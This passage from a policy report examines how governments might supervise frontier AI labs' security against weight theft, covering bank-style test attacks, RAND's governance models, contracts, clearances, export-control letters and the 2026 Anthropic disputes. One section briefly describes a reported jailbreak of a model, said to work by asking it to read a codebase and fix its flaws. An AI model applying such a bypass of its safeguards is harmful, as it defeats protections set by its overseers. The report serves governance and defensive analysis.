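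Financial supervisors have a more direct way to examine security. Since 2014 the Bank of England has run CBEST, a programme of test attacks on important banks and other financial firms. The supervisor and the firm first choose the services whose failure would do the most damage, such as payments. A specialist company then researches who would want to attack those services and what methods they use. A second company uses the same methods against the firm's live systems, while only a handful of the firm's staff know it is a test. Afterwards the firm agrees a repair plan with its supervisor.

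CBEST has no pass or fail grade. The Bank of England publishes the weaknesses that keep recurring in the tests, such as poor password controls, unpatched systems and staff who reveal too much to a plausible caller, but not individual results. This lets every other bank check for the same problems without harming the banks that were tested.

For lab security, this approach has an advantage over both nuclear and ordinary bank supervision because the test produces its own evidence. If hired attackers reach a lab's weights through a contractor's account, the supervisor can show the lab exactly how they did it without revealing an intercept or waiting for a real theft. INPO could tell from the number of unexpected shutdowns whether a nuclear plant was improving within a year or two. Real thefts of weights are too rare and too well hidden to be used this way, but a supervisor could record each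 year how long test attackers took to get in and how soon the lab noticed.

A test attack still understates the threat from a determined state. Testers work for a few months and have to obey the law, while a foreign intelligence service can wait for years, bribe an engineer or threaten a relative. Publishing only common lessons would also give five labs less anonymity than it gives Britain's many financial firms. A supervisor could reduce this problem by combining results from several years of tests, or by testing the labs together with cloud computing companies.

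### Do AI labs meet the nuclear conditions?

The leading labs are few, and if anything too few for a meeting like INPO's annual one, because a low-rated lab would face only four others, all competing for its customers and best researchers. A utility executive with a poor rating could expect offers of help, whereas a lab's rivals might try to recruit its security staff.

AI labs only partly share the consequences of each other's failures. Foreign competitors that steal from one American lab gain on all of them, and a spectacular failure at one lab can bring new laws for every lab. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, are using recent incidents to argue for rules that would cover all frontier labs. In the short run, though, a lab can benefit from a rival's embarrassment, whereas a utility with a regional monopoly could not.

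Secrecy also weakens the labs' shared fate. Every utility suffered after Three Mile Island because the accident was public. If a foreign service steals one lab's weights and the government classifies the theft, the other labs face no angry voters or new rules, and may not even know about it. INPO's private pressure worked because an accident at any plant would be public. Labs would have a similar incentive to press one another to prevent escaped models and public hacks, but much less incentive to do so for espionage, which is the problem a security partnership is meant to solve.

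Competition is the biggest practical problem. Hausman's results suggest that rivals can sustain private inspection, but an INPO team learns a plant's maintenance habits, which are not what its owner sells. A rival's engineer who spent two weeks inside an AI lab could learn its training methods, so labs would be foolish to allow it. Labs could still exchange warnings about attacks through an industry body, as the 2015 information-sharing law permits, but they would need inspectors who don't work for a competitor.

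Peach Bottom's directors listened only after the NRC had closed their plant. AI labs have no comparable regulator, because CAISI can test a model but can't close a lab that ignores it.

These differences point towards government inspectors on the banking model, with test attacks like those in CBEST and firmer deadlines than the Fed set in California. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar view about assessing models. With roughly five frontier labs, a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. But the government would need enough skilled staff to keep up with every release.

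### RAND's four models

The most detailed comparison of ways to supervise lab security comes from the research organisation RAND. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people in government, AI and cybersecurity. They then described four models for AI:

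- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress makes security rules compulsory for developers of high-risk models and gives CAISI, under a new name, the power to inspect and punish.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Only labs that meet a security standard may sell to federal agencies.
- **Industry certification.** A consortium of labs sets standards, and outside auditors check the members.
- **Self-regulation with government help.** The labs choose their own security, and the government offers intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting.

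Mitch and colleagues expect the first to achieve the most security and burden the industry most, and the last to achieve the least security and burden it least. They could not establish which kinds of regime work best because so little data on the security of regulated firms is public. Secrecy therefore makes closed-door supervision hard to evaluate as well as to watch, and a government choosing among these models relies more on judgment than on measured results.

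One of their findings is fairly clear, though: firms that check themselves do it badly. The US health department at first relied largely on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. A partnership that relies on labs' own descriptions of their security would probably make the same mistake, so a closed-door supervisor has to do its own inspections.

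The four models would leave very different things unpublished. The last column of the table is partly inference from how existing agencies work.

| Model | What the public would learn | What would stay private | Who would check the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Yearly totals without lab names; potentially the names of labs that fail to comply | Most inspection results, test attacks and repair plans | A five-member board appointed by the president; Congress |
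| Authorisation for federal use | Probably which labs hold an authorisation | Audits, scans and repair plans | Congress and its auditors |
| Industry certification | Which labs hold a certificate; failures, if the consortium publishes them | Audits and the members' discussions | Mostly the labs themselves |
| Self-regulation with government help | Whatever a lab or agency chooses to announce | Nearly everything | Inspectors general and Congress, for the agencies only |

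The industry consortium is the option most like INPO, but the case that it could work without publicity is the weakest. Mitch and colleagues note that it might have to rely on peer pressure and reputation, and so would have to be willing to publicise failures, which could deter labs from joining. They add that comparable industry bodies draw on government-authorised powers, and the AI sector has no equivalent. Authorisation for federal use carries a stronger private penalty, the loss of government business, but this affects only labs that want that business.

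Compulsory standards would deal best with the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, because every finding would come with a deadline. A lab might get 30 days to fix a critical weakness and 90 days for a moderate one, with monthly progress meetings. A lab that missed its deadline would face fines, then limits on its work, and might be named on a published list of offenders. The supervisor could rely on evidence from its own inspections and from test attacks by the NSA or CISA, so it would seldom need to show anyone an intercept.

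The fines might stop putting pressure on a lab fairly soon. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a critical violation could bring a fine of $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million for each further day, capped at about 2 percent of the lab's annual revenue. A lab with annual revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after 78 further days. Any delay beyond that would add nothing to the fine, and the supervisor would have to suspend some of the lab's work or name it publicly.

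Supervision that the public doesn't see can also end without much protest. One of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied covered security at high-risk chemical plants. CISA can no longer enforce it because Congress let the law behind it expire in 2023.

### Government evaluators inside the labs

Congress is now considering a version of closed-door supervision for AI. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. (One of RAND's hypothetical regimes has almost the same name but is a separate proposal.) According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent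 organisations.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and they can enter the control room at any hour. An evaluator based at an AI lab in the same way would learn far more than METR's investigators could in six days at OpenAI, and would not need an invitation to return.

Under the draft, however, the evaluators would mainly test models, as CAISI does now. They might notice that contractors' accounts stayed open for months, but they would have no duty to inspect the lab's security and no authority to demand a repair. If Congress wants the bill to protect model weights, it should give the evaluators both.

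The bill would create civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the gap in the middle of the government's enforcement pyramid would remain.

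A less independent form of oversight may arrive sooner. Hashim and colleagues also report that the president's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor whom the lab selects and pays has an obvious incentive to please it, and if the reports stay private, outsiders cannot tell whether an audit was thorough or lenient.

Government evaluators don't depend on the lab for their pay, but they work beside its staff every day. In 2014 ProPublica and *This American Life* published recordings that Carmen Segarra had secretly made while she was examining Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On some, her colleagues sound reluctant to press the bank about a deal that troubled them, and her boss urges her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed, which had dismissed her in 2012,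 rejected her account. The public could judge the dispute only because Segarra had broken the rules on confidentiality.

Existing regulators have some protection against this. The NRC normally moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most, and senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Labs can pay so much more than the government that AI evaluators would probably need a longer wait, though this would make them harder to recruit.

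The sponsors promise "increased transparency from frontier labs", but their November announcement does not specify whether the public would see what the evaluators found or how long a lab took to respond. In September, ARI and other groups had asked the Senate for independent, transparent evaluations because, ARI wrote in its letter, neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether labs were keeping their security commitments. If evaluators reported only to the Commerce Department, some officials would gain that insight, but the groups would not.

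The sponsors also promise due process, so a lab could presumably challenge an order it considered too harsh. But nobody outside could challenge the department's failure to issue an order it should have given. The department's inspector general or Congress could investigate, but they would first have to suspect a problem. The department could give them a reason to ask by publishing, for all the labs combined, the number of serious findings past their deadline and the age of the oldest one. These figures wouldn't help a spy break in, and similar figures from the Fed would have been embarrassing in late 2022.

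## Contracts, facility clearances and intelligence as private sanctions and rewards

Until Congress lets somebody inspect and fine AI labs, the government has to put pressure on them in other ways. It buys their models, warns them about foreign spies, lets some of them hold classified information and controls what they export. It can offer or withdraw most of these things without telling the public, so secrecy doesn't weaken them the way it weakens public shaming.

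### Six levers, from mildest to most severe

| Lever | What it costs the lab | Who decides | Can it stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning to executives or the board | Time and embarrassment; directors can no longer say they didn't know | Any agency that deals with the lab, with the originating agency's consent if the evidence is classified | Yes, if few people receive it |
| Less threat intelligence | Later warning of attacks | The NSA, the FBI or whichever agency holds the intelligence | Yes, even from the lab |
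| Fewer or slower trusted-partner approvals | Delayed sales and ground lost to rivals | The officials who run the frontier model framework | Mostly, though customers may notice |
| Tougher contract terms, or suspension | Revenue and future bids | Contracting officers and agency heads | Tougher terms can; a formal suspension is public |
| Downgraded or invalidated facility clearance | New classified work | The Pentagon's security agency | Usually, though affected agencies find out |
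| Export-control letter to one firm | Foreign sales, and possibly a whole product | The Bureau of Industry and Security | Only if outsiders can't see its effects |

An official who knows of an unrepaired flaw can bypass the security team and warn the chief executive, and then the board. The warning does the lab little harm, but it increases the directors' legal risk. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignored serious warning signs, and a dated letter from the government is good evidence that they knew. Such a letter can stay private if it goes to one board, but is more likely to leak if it goes to many companies. In 2007 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wrote confidentially to 300 chief executives and security chiefs about Chinese state hacking, and *The Times* soon reported it.

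Cutting off a lab's threat intelligence is a poor sanction because it is the easiest to hide. A lab that stops receiving warnings may conclude that nobody is attacking it. Intelligence works better as a reward. An agency could offer more detailed briefings and joint exercises to a lab that repairs its security flaws promptly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that even when intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies can pass on what they have learned from running their own secure facilities.

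A lab's early customers receive trusted-partner status, but officials must agree to the list of partners. If they approve a long list quickly, the lab starts earning sooner. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the choice of partners to affect competition, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a close relationship with the government can help a lab win contracts. At present, the approval of partners has nothing to do with a lab's own security. Officials could link the two, for instance by approving partners faster for labs that have done well in a test attack.

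### Contracts

A contract can require a lab to protect particular data, report a theft quickly and let inspectors in. For example, Pentagon contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

If a contractor falls short, the contracting officer can demand a plan to fix the problem, withhold payment, stop the work or decline to renew the contract, all without public notice. The officer also rates the contractor's performance in a database that other agencies consult and the public can't see. Formally suspended or debarred companies can't receive new federal contracts, and the government lists them on a public website so that every contracting officer can check.

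These clauses mostly protect the government's information, though. A lab could meet all 110 requirements on the server that holds Pentagon documents and leave its model weights on a badly guarded one. The government could fix this by making protection of the weights a condition of buying the model.

### Why False Claims Act cases start in secret and end in public

A lab that lies about meeting its contract terms risks a fraud case under the False Claims Act. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. The lab can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Since 2021 the Justice Department has made a point of using the Act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

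MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, told the Pentagon in January 2021 that its security score was 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025, and a whistleblower received $851,000.

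The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so neither the public nor the company can read it. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges often extend it for years while the government investigates. The seal stops the company from preparing its story or destroying evidence, and it spares an innocent company some bad publicity. The case can put private pressure on the company even while the complaint is sealed, because a company that receives a subpoena about its security records can probably infer that a case exists.

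These reasons for secrecy mostly disappear once the government decides whether to take over the case. The company has to see the accusation to answer it, and American courts presume that their records are open, so the judge normally lifts the seal. A federal appeals court upheld the seal in 2011 partly because it is temporary. The Justice Department also announces most settlements so that other contractors notice. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, sued under seal in 2015. The government declined to take over, Markus continued the case in open court, and the company settled for $9 million in 2022. A case that relied on classified evidence might never reach that stage, because the government could invoke the state secrets privilege.

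Breaking a voluntary security promise may not violate any law, which is a problem for a lab's engineers. The Act partly solves this, because a false promise in a government contract can violate it. But the Act covers only claims for government money or property, so it probably wouldn't apply to a lab that misled CAISI's testers without billing anyone.

Officials can also weaken a fraud case by continuing to pay a contractor they know has broken a requirement. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays in full despite knowing of the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material to its decision to pay. An official who quietly lets a lab put off a repair for six months while paying its invoices may therefore be giving the lab a defense.

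### How the Pentagon's security agency rates contractors

A company needs a facility clearance before it can work with classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, supervises more than 10,000 cleared sites. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a clearance. DCSA then checks who owns the company, whether foreigners could control it, and whether its senior managers qualify for personal clearances. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

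DCSA then inspects the site from time to time:

1. Inspectors interview staff, examine how the company handles classified information, and consider what a foreign intelligence service would most want from it.
2. They sort the weaknesses by how much danger each poses to classified information, and by whether it is isolated or widespread.
3. They rate the site superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory.
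4. If the rating is poor, the company has to make repairs and DCSA comes back to check. After an unsatisfactory rating, DCSA also tells the agencies whose contracts are affected.
5. If the company still fails, DCSA can invalidate its clearance. The company can't receive new classified material or win new classified contracts, but it can usually continue existing work while it makes repairs. If that doesn't work either, DCSA can revoke the clearance.

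This system is the closest the American government has to a complete enforcement pyramid for an AI lab, and nearly all of it operates in private. Invalidating a clearance is a particularly useful intermediate step because the company loses future business, but DCSA can reverse the decision as soon as the company improves. Some praise is public, however. Each year DCSA names the winners of the Cogswell Award, which goes to fewer than 1 percent of cleared sites, and contractors often announce their own superior ratings.

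Outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works, since DCSA doesn't publish individual ratings. Coverage is a known weakness. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency, then called the Defense Security Service, could not review about 60 percent of cleared sites in 2016. It should be able to review a larger share of frontier labs, since there are only a handful.

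A bigger problem for lab security is that a facility clearance covers only classified information. In early 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of material from a US Navy contractor, including plans for a submarine-launched missile. *The Washington Post* reported that the contractor had kept this material on an unclassified network. Most model weights are also kept on unclassified networks. DCSA could therefore rate a lab's secure rooms "superior" even if a spy had copied the weights from its ordinary servers. To use the clearance as a sanction for poorly guarded weights, the government would first have to make guarding them a condition of the clearance.

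### Export-control letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security can require a single company to get a licence for particular exports by sending it an "is informed" letter, without making a rule for the whole industry. The bureau doesn't publish these letters, but a company may have to disclose one if it matters to investors. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, received a letter about sales to China in August 2022 and disclosed it within a week. After receiving another in April 2025, it announced a charge of about $5.5 billion.

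The letters therefore stay secret only when their effects are hard to see. If the bureau told a lab that it needed a licence to copy an unreleased model's weights to a data centre abroad, outsiders might never know. The bureau could use this as a well-targeted sanction by withholding the licence until the lab had repaired a flaw. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic, by contrast, became public the same evening because the company had to tell its customers why two models had stopped working.

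### When does it pay to repair a flaw?

A simple calculation shows how far private sanctions can replace publicity. Suppose a lab knows of a flaw that would cost *C* to repair. The government has a chance *p* of detecting it. If it does, it imposes a private loss *L*, such as a suspended contract. There is then a chance *q* that the failure becomes public, which costs the lab a further *R* in lost customers and investors. A lab that cares only about money repairs the flaw if

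C < p(L + qR)

In an invented example, the repair costs $40 million, the government has a 50 percent chance of detecting the flaw, the private loss is $60 million and the public loss is $200 million. The lab's expected loss from not repairing the flaw is 0.5 × ($60 million + q × $200 million), or $30 million + q × $100 million.

| Chance of exposure, *q* | Expected loss with government business | Expected loss without it |
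|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect secrecy) | $30 million: no repair | $0: no repair |
| 0.1 | $40 million: break-even | $10 million: no repair |
| 0.4 | $70 million: repair | $40 million: break-even |
| 1 (full publicity) | $130 million: repair | $100 million: repair |

Repair is worthwhile for a lab with government business to lose once the risk of exposure, *q*, exceeds 0.1. If the lab has no government business, it faces no private loss, so *q* has to exceed 0.4.

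If the government wants perfect secrecy, it can still make repair worthwhile by raising the private loss above $80 million, or by using regular test attacks to raise the chance of detection above two thirds. But neither more testing nor harsher contract terms would influence a lab that sells nothing to the government. A False Claims Act case affects every part of the formula, since a whistleblower makes detection more likely, triple damages raise the private loss, and the case usually becomes public.

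The formula leaves out what the lab itself would lose if a spy used the flaw, and that loss gives the lab another reason to fix it. The formula also assumes that the lab knows roughly what the government will do, which is doubtful when officials keep their rules secret.

Real private losses are hard to estimate. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. When the government later tried to cut the company off from all federal agencies and defence contractors, Anthropic told the court that this could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", the largest private loss in the record. Much of that risk presumably came from an order forbidding anyone who did business with the military to do business with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised that prohibition.

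### Withholding intelligence leaves a lab exposed

Sharing less intelligence with a lab about its attackers seems a poor way for the NSA to punish weak defences, because it would weaken them further.

The government can give every lab the warnings it needs to protect itself, and reward good behaviour with extras such as staff vetting or joint exercises. Withholding the extras would still weaken a lab's security, but much less than withholding news of an attack in progress.

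In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and the labs would share classified information about dangerous uses of AI, starting with biological weapons. Labs would report suspicious users, high-risk prompts and signs of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. A small group of cleared experts would do most of the work. Others would get one-time briefings or tear-line versions, which leave out the most sensitive details, partly because many lab employees aren't US citizens and can't easily get clearances.

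Hersman would put firewalls around the shared data so that nobody could use it for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Intelligence could then no longer serve as a sanction, which answers the objection well. But, like the 2015 Act, the firewalls would also stop a regulator from using what labs admit, so the regulator would still need its own inspectors.

Some of the incentives Hersman suggests, such as relief from liability and safe harbours from export-control rules, would work better as rewards and sanctions than intelligence would. A lab that passes on a finding about weapons can currently break export-control rules, so it is often safer to stay silent. The government could reserve some of this protection for labs that meet a security standard. A lab that lost it would still receive warnings but might report less, so officials would have to be careful about which protections they withdrew.

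CSET discusses less ambitious arrangements, including creating an information-sharing centre for the AI industry, like those that banks and utilities have, and using the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading labs, as a single point of contact. Either would be quicker to set up than Hersman's centre, but would not by itself provide the classified computers and cleared staff needed to share an intercept.

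### When the government needs the lab

A customer with few alternative suppliers can't easily threaten to leave. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts because Boeing employees had obtained a rival's documents during a competition to launch satellites. The suspension lasted 20 months and cost Boeing a lot of business, but the Air Force made exceptions for launches it needed.

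The government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to exclude the company as a security risk or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply its models. He chose exclusion but also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In April, according to news reports that the court cites, the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

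A lab that sees this will reasonably doubt that the government would cut it off over an unpatched server. The threat is more believable when other labs can do the same work, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Small sanctions are also more believable, because the government can impose them without giving up a model it relies on. DCSA can invalidate a clearance without interrupting existing work, and a contracting officer can withhold part of a payment.

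### Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts

Officials can also use a security sanction to win a dispute about something other than security. The best-documented example began in late 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

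Anthropic publicly refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. The law he cited defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before using that law, the Pentagon must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

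Anthropic challenged the decision in California, and in August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the evidence in detail:

- The Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute.
- Its justification was a four-page memo, dated three days after the announcement, which complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
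- The memo warned that Anthropic could disable its models during a military operation. The government offered no evidence for this and later dropped the claim.
- Nothing in the record showed which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.
- The day after the formal designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing national security work. This is the best argument for the exclusion, because a military that can't see inside a model has to trust whoever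 trained it, and a supplier with strong views about how the model should be used may be harder to trust. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned several similar rulings since 2018.

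Whichever court is right, the dispute was about how the Pentagon could use a model and whether it could trust the supplier, not about a foreign spy getting in. Anthropic could have had the best-protected weights in the industry and still lost the contracts. This damages responsive regulation, because a sanction gives a firm a reason to improve its security only if the firm believes better security would have prevented the sanction. Other labs may also tell their government partners less if they think an unrelated dispute could turn those partners against them.

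The Pentagon might have faced less scrutiny if it had been more secretive. The government put the whole administrative record on the public docket, which let Judge Lin compare the official reasons with the emails. But the law used in the California case also lets the Pentagon limit disclosure of a designation. An article in Lawfare explains that when the Pentagon does this, the law bars federal courts from reviewing actions taken "under such authority", though it argues that Anthropic would have had several ways around this. Officials can also put pressure on a company without a designation. As Judge Lin noted, the Pentagon could enforce its wishes by quietly declining to sign future contracts, and a company would find it very hard to prove why.

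### The export-control directive of June 2026

The directive that made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 raises a different problem, because the government barely explained it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government sent a letter ordering the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, without giving specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic cut off access for Americans too, to be sure it complied.

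Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The government described the evidence only verbally. As far as the company could tell, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic tested the method and concluded that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

This account comes from a company with an obvious interest in the outcome, and the government may have known something it couldn't reveal. If a foreign service had been using the jailbreak, for example, officials might have learned of it from an intercept. But an official with a weak reason would have written the same letter. RUSI sees the directive as part of a pattern of singling Anthropic out, though no published document shows that the Commerce Department shared the Pentagon's motives.

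Whatever its motive, the directive had a practical flaw as a security measure. The government had published no standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model that resists all of them. The company therefore couldn't have known beforehand what would trigger the letter, or afterwards exactly what to fix. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

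Courts already require something like this when the government labels an organisation a security threat. Judge Lin cites rulings on alleged terrorist groups and Chinese military companies that require the government, except in urgent cases, to first give the organisation notice, its unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. The government could follow the same steps, in private, before using any of the more severe levers against a lab. The lab would learn what it had done wrong, and a cleared reviewer, such as an inspector general, could check the classified evidence and confirm that the sanction followed from a recorded security failure.

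## What a security clearance does to the people who hold it

A lab can receive classified evidence only through people who hold security clearances, meaning the government has decided they may see classified information. A clearance lets a lab's security chief learn of threats that nobody else at the company knows about. But it also gives the government lasting control over what the chief may say, and often over whether the chief can keep the job.

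### How a lab employee gets a clearance

Employees can't apply for a security clearance themselves. Their company must hold a facility clearance and submit the request for them. Under the federal rule for cleared contractors, published by eCFR, it can do this only for people who need classified information to work on a classified contract. It must keep its requests to a minimum and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees" for later.

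This is awkward for lab security, because the engineers who guard a lab's ordinary servers may not work on its classified contracts. The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate programme that shares classified information about cyber threats with companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. That programme would suit those engineers better, if the department accepts AI labs as critical infrastructure.

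Once the company has put an employee forward, the process runs like this:

1. The employee fills in a long questionnaire about matters such as relatives, foreign contacts, debts and criminal record. The company's security officer may check that it is complete but may not use the answers for anything else.
2. Investigators check records and may interview the employee and people who know them. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.
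3. Officials decide whether giving the employee access is clearly consistent with national security. They can grant temporary access in the meantime, normally for no more than a year.
4. The employee signs a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness.

Even with a clearance, an employee may see a particular secret only if they need to know it, and the government keeps checking on them for as long as they hold the clearance.

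The nondisclosure agreement is with the government, not the lab, so it still applies after the employee changes jobs. It lasts for life unless the government releases the employee in writing. Someone who isn't sure whether a fact is classified has to ask an official before repeating it.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that the clearance process is too slow for a crisis in which the government needs many outside experts at once. A lab that waits until an attack to put its engineers forward for clearance will probably be too late.

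### When the government refuses

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington State where the US Navy refitted its Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the board that reviews federal employment disputes, and the official who first heard the case ruled that the Navy had to justify refusing the clearance.

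In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the Navy had followed the proper steps in denying a clearance, but not whether the Navy's judgment was right. The Court reasoned that a clearance decision tries to predict how someone will behave, and that outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess it. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and officials can refuse one for reasons other than the person's own conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country.

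The *Egan* ruling leaves room for Congress to provide for outside review, because the Court said that judges traditionally hold back in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Fisher (2009) points out in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that the case was originally about what a statute meant, although officials often cite it to claim almost unchecked presidential power over secrets.

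It is also unclear whether courts can hear a claim that a clearance denial was unconstitutional, for example because of religious discrimination. FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls this a recurring source of confusion. In 2025 a federal judge struck down an executive order that, among other things, suspended clearances at the law firm Perkins Coie, and the government appealed. An engineer whose only complaint is that investigators misjudged their finances can appeal within the government but is unlikely to succeed in court.

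### Labs with many foreign staff

People who aren't US citizens "do not qualify for a security clearance", according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The government can give a foreigner a limited authorisation, up to the Secret level, for one project, but only if the project urgently needs the person's rare skill and no suitable American is readily available. This authorisation never covers intelligence information, so the NSA couldn't use it to show a foreign engineer an intercept.

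This affects AI labs more than most defence contractors. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of these researchers can get clearances, because the figure includes naturalised citizens and people who only studied overseas. But a naturalised researcher with parents in China may well have trouble getting one, for the reason the Court gave in *Egan*. A lab's cleared staff could easily end up not including the people who best understand its models.

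Officials have considered going further by barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June 2026 executive order. As an alternative, Just Security proposes vetting employees according to the damage they could do. Most would need only basic checks, people who test unreleased models would get closer scrutiny of their foreign contacts, and the few who can move raw weights would face the most thorough investigation.

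The government could help by doing some of this vetting. Under California law, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a job candidate must let the candidate ask for a copy of the report, and the report could warn a real spy. If the government did the checks instead, it could withhold the details and send the lab only a recommendation. But an engineer who lost access might then never learn why, and the lab would have to trust the recommendation without seeing the evidence.

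### The colleagues who have to fix the problem

Suppose an intercept shows that a foreign intelligence service has planted a back door in the software that manages a lab's training servers. The NSA briefs the lab's cleared security chief in a secure room. To remove the back door, the security chief needs six engineers, two of whom are foreign, and a week with the servers out of use. The chief executive, who has no clearance, must approve the downtime.

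If the chief orders a rebuild and calls it routine maintenance, engineers who don't know about the intrusion may restore the servers from last month's backup, which already contains the back door. The chief can't tell them the date of the intrusion, or even hint at it, without risking prosecution.

A tear-line solves much of this. The NSA could write an unclassified warning that all six engineers could read, naming the software and advising the lab to rebuild only from copies made before a certain date.

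It works less well once the engineers start asking questions. They may find that the old copies no longer run, and ask whether they could block the software's internet connection instead. The chief may know from the briefing that this won't work, because the intruders have another way in, but can't say so until the NSA approves a new sentence. The chief executive will want to know how certain the warning is before losing a week of training, and the chief can only answer "trust me". That may be enough at a company where the two have worked together for years, but it is less likely to be enough for a new board.

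A cleared security chief can help most before the NSA finishes the tear-line, because the chief knows which details the engineers will need and an analyst who has never seen the lab's systems doesn't. The two could write the warning together and answer the obvious follow-up questions in advance.

The eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* partly addresses the management problem by requiring a cleared company to appoint a senior manager who holds a clearance and makes decisions based on classified threat reports. The board can formally exclude other executives and directors from classified information if it declares that they can't harm the company's classified work. But a director with no influence over the classified contracts might still vote on the budget for protecting model weights. If the lab puts its classified work in a subsidiary, the cleared manager might not run the parent company.

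A classified warning may concern the company's own chief executive. Suppose a security chief learned in a classified briefing that the chief executive was having an affair with someone US officials believed Chinese intelligence had recruited. The security chief couldn't tell uncleared directors without the government's permission.

### What the auditors found

In 2010 the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed 56 industry representatives about cyber threats to critical infrastructure. Only 27 percent said the government was giving them timely and usable threat information to a great or moderate extent, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010). The figure for access to classified or sensitive information was 16 percent, according to Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Tensions Between Public, Private Sector*.

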